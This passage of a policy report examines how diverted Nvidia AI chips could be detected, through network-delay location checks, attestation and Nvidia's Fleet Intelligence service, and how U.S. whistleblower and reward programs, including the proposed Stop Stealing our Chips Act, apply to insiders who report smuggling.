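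A lack of proof would not settle whether Nvidia broke the law, because the EAR also treat awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. Huang said he learned of the U.S. investigation in 2024, and Nvidia did not stop selling until June 2025. The boxes alone would probably not have shown that diversion was likely. A warning from U.S. officials, followed by a customer's refusal to open some of the boxes, would be stronger evidence. Nvidia's inspection reports should give the date of that refusal, which investigators could compare with the dates of the last sales.

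## Checking where a chip is by technical means

Inspectors at Megaspeed's sites depended on what the company let them see. Once a server is running and online, a supplier or government agency can also check its location remotely. The usual method, location verification, works because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a message within a few milliseconds cannot be thousands of kilometers from the computer that sent it.

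### From delay to distance

The method needs a landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known address. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, the verifier can then convert the delay into a distance. The chip can be no farther away than

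d = v × (T − p) / 2

where T is the measured time, p is the shortest time in which the chip could sign the reply, and v is the speed of the signal. The division by two accounts for the return trip. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of travel time adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. A signal would take 3 milliseconds to travel there and back over a straight fiber. Cables take detours and routers add delay, so suppose the landmark measures 9 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign. By the formula, the chip is at most 200 × (9 − 1) / 2 = 800 kilometers from the landmark.

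That figure is the radius of a circle around Singapore that takes in all of Peninsular Malaysia, much of Sumatra and part of southern Thailand. The measurement therefore can't show which country the chip is in, let alone which building. But it can rule out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would need at least 26 milliseconds of travel time.

Additional landmarks narrow the area because the chip must lie inside every circle. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 1.5 milliseconds, the chip is within 50 kilometers of that city. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. Accuracy of 20 miles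 would usually identify the country but not the data center, and could leave doubt about a site close to a border.

Congestion, detours and slow signing all make the chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply is weak evidence of diversion. The landmark should repeat the test and keep the fastest result. The signing time also has to be predictable. If the verifier knew only that signing takes between 1 and 21 milliseconds, a slow signature could add 2,000 kilometers to the radius and bring Shenzhen inside the circle.

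Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that fast private lines could make a chip seem closer than it is, mainly if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. Using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, gives a safer limit but a larger circle. In the Singapore example, the radius grows to 1,200 kilometers, which still excludes Shenzhen. The safer limit does not protect against the other risk they describe, in which someone takes control of a landmark and falsifies the measurements.

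### Proving which chip answered

A quick reply proves only that some device is nearby. An ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer in place of an H200 shipped to China months earlier. The verifier therefore also needs attestation, cryptographic proof of which chip replied.

Each modern AI chip contains a unique secret key. The chip uses it to sign a random number sent by the landmark, and the verifier checks the signature against a record from the manufacturer. Because the number is new each time, an old signature can't be reused. If another computer forwards the number to a chip in Shenzhen, the extra distance delays the signature, which exposes the relay.

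Checking a chip's location by network delay works only if the delay is measured while the chip signs. If a company checks a chip's identity in the morning and measures the delay to its server in the afternoon, the two results may come from different machines.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tool for checking where its chips are, Fleet Intelligence, began mainly as a way to keep data centers running smoothly. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional location feature. Nvidia then announced the wider service, which it said customers could choose to install. The service is free, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data center chips.

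The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service readings such as power use, temperature, workload and errors, along with details of the machine's hardware and software. It only reads data and can't change how the chips work. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can see what it collects.

For attestation, the agent gathers measurements of the chip's configuration, and the chip signs them with its built-in credentials. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia runs the check daily or on demand.

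The agent's manual, Nvidia's *Usage*, lists five supported chip generations: Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. But Nvidia's technical introduction to the service limits attestation to Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, so the service can monitor the models in many of the charged cases but cannot prove their identity. The limit may not be permanent. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the delay check already works on the H100, and TechRound cites an Nvidia official as saying the company was looking at options for older generations.

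It is less clear how Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* service establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses communication delays, as Nvidia's 2025 demonstrations reportedly did. The service's release notes through version 1.6 list no such feature. They do describe "compute zones", which group machines by site, but the operator supplies these labels, so an auditor should treat them as the operator's statements rather than measurements.

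| What an auditor wants to know | What the service offers | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips are there? | An inventory, with signed checks for Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Strong for those two generations, weaker for older ones |
| Where are they? | The operator's zone label and, reportedly, delay measurements | Depends on whether Nvidia supplies the measurements |
| Are they still running? | The time each machine last reported | Good, though a gap can have innocent causes |
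| Has anyone altered the report? | Nvidia's digital signature on the file | Strong |
| Is the list complete? | Only machines that the operator has enrolled | Needs comparison with sales records |

According to Nvidia, a valid signature on a report proves that its service produced the report and that nobody has changed it since. The report covers only enrolled servers, so an operator that enrolled 300 of its 400 would still get a valid report listing 300. Operators can also remove a machine from the service, for instance when they retire it, so an auditor would need to ask what happened to each machine that disappeared from the reports.

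### What the new requirement leaves open

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips "for BIS audits". BIS officers could use the reports to decide what to inspect, starting with machines that have stopped reporting.

According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not give a start date, list the covered models or say what would happen to an operator that declines. It also did not say whether BIS would receive data outside an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that no enforcement procedure has been published. Nvidia could presumably respond to a refusal by putting the operator on its no-sell list.

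The requirement apparently doesn't apply to a U.S.-owned neocloud with a data center in Malaysia. Such companies are also exempt from the new five-country license requirement, so a buyer that is American only on paper could avoid both.

The coverage figure is also hard to interpret because Nvidia did not disclose how many chips are in use. Megaspeed, a customer under investigation, may have bought roughly 16,000 servers, which would hold about 130,000 chips, more than the 100,000 Nvidia reports for the whole service.

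### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsor the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

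The bill lets Commerce choose the mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so signal delay is not required. Periodic on-site audits or inventories would count, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a company could prepare for each visit. The objection is fair, given the staged inspections alleged in the Super Micro case, though Commerce could require unannounced visits in its rules. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long, but they are upper limits and Commerce could act sooner.

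The committee's bill also directs Commerce to study further safeguards against misuse and theft of the chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

In November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill contained the act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the act in the final package. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the text had changed little and would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". As of early December, negotiators had not released the final package and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year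 for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disputes this, and told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

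Nvidia's decision to require its own location tool weakens the claim that checking is infeasible. The objection that it is untested still has some force, because nobody has published results from running the delay check on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to defeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a system of this kind would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think about one year is enough. They cite costs of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The highest annual figure would buy only about 44 of the servers in the Earthmade case.

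Security is a more serious concern. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). That argument is strongest against chips that can be disabled remotely or that stop working in a forbidden country. A location check needs only a signed reply, and a mistaken result would lead to questions rather than shut down a data center. It still adds some risk, since any new firmware can contain flaws and a database of chip locations would attract spies.

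Companies also fear losing customers. In Townhall, former congressman Todd Tiahrt compares the bill and two related ones with the satellite export rules that Congress passed in 1998 with his vote. Foreign manufacturers responded to those rules by marketing satellites without American parts, and reform took nearly 15 years. Tiahrt notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

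The satellite precedent is a warning about rules that are hard to undo, but the Huawei figures are poor evidence against location checks because they cover sales inside China, where export controls already keep out Nvidia's best chips. A buyer in Malaysia might welcome a check that made a license easier to get. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers there, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approved, "we're going to do it".

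### Chips that never answer

Location checks work best on an operator that has agreed to them. The owner of a smuggled server has no reason to install Nvidia's software agent, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology. The committee's version of the bill would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers, so it apparently would not cover a chip already abroad unless someone moved or resold it.

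A chip in a box can't respond to the delay check, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the check has little value during shipping and storage, when much of the alleged diversion took place. A location check would not have tracked the 27 Earthmade servers on their alleged trip to China, but it could have shown that none of them ever responded from Malaysia.

To treat a chip's failure to report as a warning, the verifier needs a list of the serial numbers of the chips that should report and a date by which they should do so. Servers can sit in boxes for months, so a short deadline would cause many false alarms, while a long one would give smugglers more time before the verifier noticed a missing chip.

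For chips that are boxed or offline, Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby U.S. embassy or consulate. The disruption would be modest, because data centers already replace faulty chips. One operator swapped out about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s a year. But BIS would have to build the registry, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize fake chips.

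These checks, like site visits, do not identify remote users. If the chips that Alibaba reportedly rented from Megaspeed stayed in Malaysia, they could all have passed a daily location check.

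## What insiders can report today

Staff at sellers, shippers, banks and data centers may learn about diversion long before an official does. Servers that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia can pass every location check, but the employee who sends the invoices knows who the customer is. Insiders can report diversion in several places, but U.S. law offers them little money or protection if their information concerns only export control violations.

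### What different employees see

| Insider | What they may know | What filings and visits miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales staff | What the customer said about the real destination | A filing contains only the declared destination |
| Compliance officers | Which orders they put on hold, and who wanted them released | An inspector sees the goods after that argument is over |
| Freight forwarders' staff | New labels, repacked boxes and instructions for a second flight | U.S. filings rarely cover the second flight |
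| Data center technicians | Machines that never start up or that leave after an inspection | A visit covers one day |
| Accountants | Who really pays, and invoices that match no delivery | Customs officers don't normally see the payments |
| Bankers | Money that passes straight through a small company | Export filings don't name the payer's own funder |

The cases described so far include people in several of these jobs, among them Cadence's technicians, Super Micro's compliance staff and the warehouse workers in Operation Gatekeeper.

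None of these insiders would have known everything. A warehouse worker can see that someone changed the labels but may not know whether BIS licensed the shipment. A tip is therefore most useful when it gives investigators something to check, such as a serial number, an air waybill or the name of someone who has relevant emails.

Berkeley Lab's training page *How Does the Government Learn About Export Violations* describes employee tips as a "surprisingly common" source of leads for export investigators, but gives no figures. It adds that customers and sales representatives sometimes report a company to gain leverage in a dispute. Such tips can still be accurate, but investigators have more reason to look for independent evidence.

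### The BIS tip line

BIS takes tips by telephone and through an online form. This is the most direct channel for reporting chip diversion because it covers any suspected export violation involving American goods or foreign-made goods under U.S. controls. Such violations can include a resale between two Asian companies.

Tipsters can stay anonymous, but BIS's *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form* warns that the agency may be unable to investigate a tip without enough detail, and agents can't ask follow-up questions if a tipster leaves no contact details. If tipsters give their names, ECRA requires BIS to keep those names confidential, and tipsters can ask the agency to limit who sees their names internally.

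BIS pays nothing for a tip. Its tip form does not mention retaliation, and ECRA gives employees no right to sue an employer who retaliates after guessing who reported them. The Senate has passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which would add awards and protections for whistleblowers to ECRA.

### The Justice Department's award pilot

Since August 2024, the Justice Department's Criminal Division has offered awards for information about corporate crime. The department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page, updated in October 2026, lists sanctions offenses and "trade, tariff, and customs fraud" among the subjects covered, but not export controls.

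The Justice Department's whistleblower program covers customs fraud, and a tipster could argue that a false export filing qualifies. The program also covers fraud against the United States, and the Super Micro defendants are charged with conspiring to defraud the United States. But Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants* (2026) describes that subject as fraud in procurement and federal programs, which does not fit chip smuggling well. The department has sole discretion over whether to pay, and a tipster cannot appeal.

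Awards come out of forfeited assets, so a BIS fine with no forfeiture would earn a tipster nothing. The forfeiture must also exceed $1 million after costs. Under the original guidance from the Department of Justice (2024), tipsters can receive up to 30 percent of the first $100 million and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million. On a $50 million forfeiture, they could receive at most $15 million.

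The program had received more than 1,000 submissions by December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Snitch Online*. But in October 2026, the program's website still listed the forms for claiming an award as "available soon".

Tipsters can stay anonymous only if a lawyer submits the information for them, and they must identify themselves before the department pays them. If a company retaliates, the department can deny it cooperation credit or take enforcement action against it. That may deter retaliation, but the guidance gives a fired employee no right to sue.

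### The Treasury program

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives banks' suspicious activity reports, has its own award program. BIS pointed tipsters to it in 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *New U.S. Department of Commerce Policy Further Incentivizes Disclosures* (2023). The program covers the Bank Secrecy Act, the main anti-money-laundering law for banks, and three laws used for sanctions and similar controls, but not ECRA.

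Congress chose those laws in December 2022, when ECRA was already the basis for export controls. Before 2018, prosecutors brought some export cases under one of the three, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) points out. The firm that published the article represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in a new award program, but FinCEN's text supports its reading.

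Under FinCEN's proposed rule, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), a BIS penalty alone would not qualify a whistleblower for an award, but it could add to one. The Treasury or the Justice Department must first win a case under one of the covered laws, with more than $1 million in penalties. FinCEN can then also pay a share of what other federal agencies, potentially including BIS, collect because of the same tip.

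Even a money laundering charge may not qualify a tipster for an award, because the proposed rule counts violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, and the main criminal money laundering statute is in a different part of federal law. A tipster in a case like Earthmade's, with charges of smuggling, export violations and money laundering, might therefore receive nothing. A case in which the servers went to a company under Treasury sanctions would fit the program much better.

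Once its rule is final, FinCEN plans to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects, excluding forfeited property. The Justice Department pilot shares only forfeited property. An insider who reports a smuggling ring can hardly know whether the case will end in a fine or a forfeiture, but since July 2026 the Justice Department has let people apply to both programs. It automatically disqualifies only those who receive an award elsewhere for the same misconduct.

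People outside the United States can receive FinCEN awards, but certain foreign officials cannot. The Malaysian official who allegedly received an email about Earthmade's servers would probably be ineligible. Anyone can submit a tip anonymously without a lawyer, but must have a lawyer to claim an award anonymously, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026).

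FinCEN's program also comes with a legal ban on retaliation against employees who report to the government or only to their employer. Separate laws protect staff at most banks. The ban applies to reports about the laws the program covers, so an employee who reported only an unlicensed chip export might not be covered by it.

FinCEN receives about 87 submissions a year, while the Justice Department pilot gets 30 to 60 a week. Under the proposed rule, FinCEN could pass tips to BIS and foreign police, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

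### Securities law and false claims suits

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays awards, but only for violations of securities law. To qualify, an insider at a listed server maker would have to report that the company had misled investors, for example by hiding how much of its revenue came from illegal sales. Super Micro's shareholders make a similar accusation in their lawsuit. The SEC pays 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million. Anonymous tipsters need a lawyer.

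The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies, their contractors and their agents from punishing an employee for reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or fraud against shareholders, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. Zuckerman Law, another firm that represents whistleblowers, says the protection also covers warnings to a supervisor.

Export violations are not on that list. But diversion often involves lying to a supplier by email, which may be wire fraud. An employee who reports forged end-user statements may therefore have better protection than one who reports only a missing license.

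The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf when someone defrauds it of money, and keep a share of what they recover. Smugglers lie to the government in export filings, but they usually aren't asking it for payment. The act might apply if a server maker sold to a federal agency while falsely certifying that it followed export law. These suits begin under seal, but the person who sued usually becomes known later. The act also bans retaliation, but only for reports connected to false claims.

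The future of these suits is uncertain. A federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024, and the case was on appeal in 2025 (Grunewald, 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*).

| Channel | Covers a case that involves only ECRA | Pays | Anonymity | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS tip line | Yes | No | Yes | Confidentiality only |
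| Justice Department pilot | Not on its list of subjects | Share of forfeited assets | Through a lawyer | The department can penalize the employer |
| FinCEN | No | 10 to 30 percent, once the rule is final | Yes | Yes, for reports about the laws it covers |
| SEC | No | 10 to 30 percent | Through a lawyer | Yes, for reports about securities violations |
| False claims suits | No | Share of the recovery | Not usually | Yes, for reports about false claims |

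### An employee of a foreign reseller

Much of the alleged diversion took place outside the United States, and the gap is widest for people there. For example, a warehouse manager at a small reseller in Kuala Lumpur might see colleagues repacking 40 servers for Shenzhen, worth about $11.3 million at the price in the Earthmade case.

An employee of a small, unlisted reseller can tell BIS, which could seek a civil penalty of up to $22.6 million, but she would get no share of it. The SEC program is unlikely to help because her employer is not a listed company. FinCEN or the Justice Department could pay her only if prosecutors or the Treasury won a suitable case and collected the money. The reseller may have no assets in the United States and may not be able to pay a large penalty. Its American supplier could pay one, but she probably doesn't know what the supplier's staff knew.

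American law might not protect her job either. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected a retaliation claim by a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens in China, because the SEC whistleblower program's protections did not apply abroad. Foreigners can still send tips, and the SEC has received them from more than 130 countries, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

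BIS's promise of confidentiality might be the best protection for an employee in Malaysia who reports a shipment, but it protects her less if only three people in her office knew about the shipment. She may do better to tell the Malaysian authorities, who have required permits for re-exports of U.S. AI chips since July 2025 and can search the warehouse before the servers leave. Whether she could then keep her job would depend on Malaysian law.

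### Tips on the record

The clearest public example of a tip is the one that led to Singapore's arrests in February 2025 and then to fraud charges against three men. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said the police had received an anonymous tip that did not come from any country. He repeated this when a reporter asked whether the United States had requested the arrests, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

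The tip concerned servers that might contain Nvidia chips and were bound for Malaysia, and possibly for an unknown destination after that, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025). Singapore police investigated before they raided the companies. They found customs documents that might have misstated the final destination, but the documents alone had apparently not prompted an investigation. Police did not learn from the tip where the servers had ended up, so Singapore still had to ask Malaysia and the United States.

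Chambers instead links the raids to media reports about intermediaries in Singapore. The minister's account is more reliable because he was responsible for the police and addressed the question directly. Press coverage may still have encouraged the police to take the tip seriously. The region was already under suspicion, since Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to Fortune.

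Singapore has not said who sent the tip in its case, so IAPS is guessing when it cites the case as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. The tip could have come from an employee, a competitor or a customer in a dispute.

The Gatekeeper investigation is the other possible example, but the information that led agents to the New Jersey warehouse is unattributed and may have come from an insider, a supplier or another agency. There is less reason to assume a tip in other cases. The Commerce Department says its own monitoring prompted the Megaspeed investigation. In the Earthmade case, an insider may have handed over the email about the servers' move to China, but agents often get emails with a search warrant.

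### Reporting inside the company first

An employee who suspects diversion can also tell the employer, which can stop the next shipment the same day, while BIS might take weeks to act. But if a senior manager is involved, an internal report could give that manager time to destroy evidence and find out who complained. At Super Micro, a cofounder allegedly worked against the compliance staff.

The available evidence suggests that most whistleblowers try their employer first, though companies worry that awards tempt employees to go straight to the government. According to IAPS, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal year 2021 had already used internal channels. That figure excludes everyone who complained internally and went no further, whether because the company fixed the problem or because they gave up.

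The award programs try to reward internal reporting with deadlines. Under the Justice Department's guidance, if an employee tells the company first and the department within 120 days, the department treats the date of the internal report as the date the employee reported to it. The company can generally avoid prosecution if it reports the misconduct itself within 120 days of the employee's complaint. This applies even if the employee has already gone to the department, but not once the department has contacted the company. Paul, Weiss' *Race to Report* discusses these deadlines.

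The rules work less well for compliance officers and auditors, who are among the people most likely to notice diversion. FinCEN would make them wait 120 days after finding evidence before they could submit it for an award, while the largest shipments alleged in the Super Micro case took only a few weeks.

The waiting period is meant to let companies investigate and disclose problems themselves. It makes sense for an error in old paperwork but could do harm when servers are about to leave. The Justice Department's 2024 guidance has a similar wait, but waives it when compliance staff reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to prevent a crime likely to harm national security. FinCEN's proposal describes no such exception. A compliance officer can still call BIS immediately, but without any prospect of an award.

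A credible internal report may give a company knowledge of the violation under the EAR, after which it can't lawfully keep supplying or servicing the diverted machines. An honest company would therefore want to hear early, but one that would rather not know has a motive to make its hotline hard to use.

The Semiconductor Industry Association says its members let employees report chip diversion anonymously, but has not said which members do, according to IAPS. McGuireWoods' *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) advises companies to make internal reporting channels "accessible, credible, and responsive". For a chip seller, an accessible hotline would be open to staff at foreign subsidiaries, in their own languages, and ideally to employees of distributors and warehouses, because many of the people who see boxes being relabeled don't work for the server maker.

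A hotline's credibility depends mainly on who reads the reports. Employees have little reason to trust it if their reports go to the sales department. Reports about senior executives should go directly to independent directors. The company also has to make sure its confidentiality agreements don't discourage employees from contacting the government. According to Debevoise, the FinCEN proposal would prohibit agreements that do.

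Responding to an employee's report means holding the shipment while someone investigates, then telling the employee that the company has acted. Cadence kept exporting to a customer after a credit manager reported doubts about it. The customer turned out to be an alias of a listed university.

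## Paying for tips: the proposed reward program

Someone who reports an illegal chip shipment to BIS can expect confidentiality but no money. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would let the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, give people who report violations a share of the resulting fines. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025 and modeled it on the SEC's award program. The Senate passed a revised version on May 20, 2026 (full text in the Congressional Record, 2026), but the bill is not yet law.

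### From tip to payment

Under the Senate's text, individuals can apply for an award, including foreigners living abroad, and several people can report together. Companies can't apply, nor can federal employees doing their jobs or anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list, the Entity List or BIS's Denied Persons List, which names people who have lost their export privileges. The Entity List exclusion seems to cover only people named on the list, so an ordinary employee of Megaspeed could probably still apply.

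The tip must be "original information", meaning it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis, not just from news reports or official proceedings. The person must also volunteer it before any official asks. Because analysis counts, an outside researcher who found diversion by comparing trade records might qualify too.

The department must also not already know the information from another source, a rule that could penalize a sensible tipster. For example, the warehouse manager in Kuala Lumpur might report the 40 repacked servers to the Malaysian authorities first. If they tell BIS before she does, she may lose her award. A House amendment would fix this by making an exception for the original source of the information.

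A tipster could report through a secure website or anonymously, with or without a lawyer. To get an award, she would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury, and the Commerce Department could require her name before paying. The text does not explain how an anonymous person can swear to a statement. The SEC has an anonymous tipster's lawyer keep a signed copy, and Commerce could presumably do the same.

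The department would then have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if it was, would have to open a formal investigation. Smugglers can move servers in days, so BIS would need to act much faster on a shipment about to leave. The department would also have to update the tipster at least every 90 days, though it could leave out anything that might compromise the case.

If the information led to a fine, the Commerce Secretary could pay the tipster 10 to 30 percent of the amount collected. The percentage would depend on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Payment is optional under the Senate's text, which uses the word "may", so a tipster could meet every condition and still receive nothing.

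Under the bill, compliance officers, internal auditors and some senior managers generally could not receive awards for what they learned in those roles. They could if 120 days had passed since they reported the problem inside the company, if they reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation, or if the conduct was likely to cause "significant financial harm". The second exception might have helped a compliance officer at Super Micro who learned of the alleged replicas. The wording of the third suits securities fraud better than smuggling, where the main harm is to national security. The bill would be better with an exception for national security, like the one in the Justice Department's 2024 guidance.

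The bill does not expressly bar awards to people who took part in the smuggling, but the department might deny a conspirator an award under the bill's bar on information obtained by criminal means. IAPS points out that the three exceptions also seem to apply to this bar, so someone who stole company files could become eligible after 120 days. That is probably a drafting mistake.

### Protection against retaliation

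The bill would make it illegal for an employer to fire, demote, threaten or harass a whistleblower for a lawful report. An employee could sue in federal court and, if she won, get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. She would normally have up to six years to sue. Someone who knowingly made a false report would have no protection.

The Senate's text may not protect an employee who has complained only to her employer. It bans retaliation for internal reports, but defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC's whistleblower law, which has a similar definition, did not protect an employee who had reported only internally. The House amendment would explicitly cover internal reports and forbid employers to stop people from contacting the department.

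Neither version states that the protection applies abroad, so the manager in Kuala Lumpur could qualify for an award but probably could not sue her employer in an American court.

### Where the money would come from

Fines from cases that began because of a whistleblower or depended on one would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The department could use the fund to pay awards, review and investigate reports, and run the website. Once it had paid all outstanding awards, it could also spend the money on general export enforcement.

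Grunewald, of IAPS, argues that the penalties BIS already collects should be enough to start the program. IAPS puts the median annual total since fiscal 2011 at $29 million, including criminal penalties. But the fund would not receive most of that money, because it would take only fines from whistleblower cases. The $252 million Applied Materials penalty, for example, would have added nothing unless a tip had led to the case. BIS would have to pay the program's first costs from its existing budget.

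The Senate's version would send the fund's unspent money to the Treasury at the end of each year, except what the department needed for outstanding awards. A year without large fines could then leave little to pay the staff who review tips. The House amendment would let the fund keep at least $100 million.

### How the text has changed

The version the U.S. Senate received in April 2025 gave the department tighter deadlines than later versions did. The table compares it with the version the Senate passed and with the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Tom Kean offered in June.

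| | Introduced, April 2025 | Passed by the Senate, May 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum fine for an award | None | None | More than $1 million |
| Payment to an eligible tipster | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Deadline for investigations | 180 days, unless the case is complex | "Reasonable amount of time" | "Reasonable amount of time" |
| Updates to the tipster | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 |
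| Statement under penalty of perjury | Not required | Required for an award | Not required |
| Excluded by government lists | People under Treasury sanctions | Also people on the Denied Persons List and Entity List | People under Treasury sanctions or on the Denied Persons List |
| Forfeited property | Not mentioned | Mentioned, but not used to calculate awards | Counts toward the program only if proceeds reach the fund |

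The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* still listed updates every 30 days when the Senate passed the bill, although its text by then allowed 90 days between updates. Some descriptions also attribute the $1 million minimum to the bill in general, but neither Senate version includes it.

That minimum would exclude many ordinary export cases. BIS's civil enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 averaged roughly $245,000, not counting Cadence. The minimum would matter less for AI hardware, because the maximum penalty for diverting two servers at the Earthmade price of $282,000 each is about $1.1 million. A minimum saves staff from calculating small awards, and a guaranteed award is probably worth more to a potential tipster than the chance of a small discretionary one.

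The House amendment would also cover violations from before the law took effect, if the tip came afterwards. Insiders who know about diversion in 2024 or 2025 would then have a reason to come forward, but those who have already told BIS everything they know might get nothing.

### Progress in Congress

In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal urging BIS to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). Representatives Tom Kean, Jr., a Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Democrat, introduced a House version that December. Its cosponsors included the chairman and the senior Democrat of the Select Committee on China, according to *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (2025), published by Kean's office. The House Foreign Affairs Committee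 approved the bill 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

The Senate passed its bill without a recorded vote a month later. The House kept the bill "at the desk", which allowed a vote without first sending the bill to a committee. On June 18 Kean offered his version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Not every amendment offered gets a vote. The Rules Committee allowed more than 300 amendments to that bill and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. The House passed its defense bill in July.

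There is no public sign that the reward program is in the final defense bill, which was still unreleased in early December. Eastland reported that leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, but did not mention the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. Negotiators could still have included it, since smaller provisions often get no press coverage. If they did not, the House has until this Congress ends in early January 2027 to pass the Senate's bill. After that, sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

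### Two awards

If an engineer's tip led to a penalty as large as Applied Materials' $252.5 million, and the company paid in full, the award would be between about $25 million and $76 million. Under the Senate's text, two engineers who reported jointly would split it equally, so each could receive up to about $38 million. An employee of the trade compliance group would have to fit one of the exceptions to qualify.

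The award depends on the fine collected, which can be much less than the fine announced. For example, BIS suspended half of Cadence's $95.3 million civil penalty. If only the other half counted, the award would be about $4.8 million to $14.3 million.

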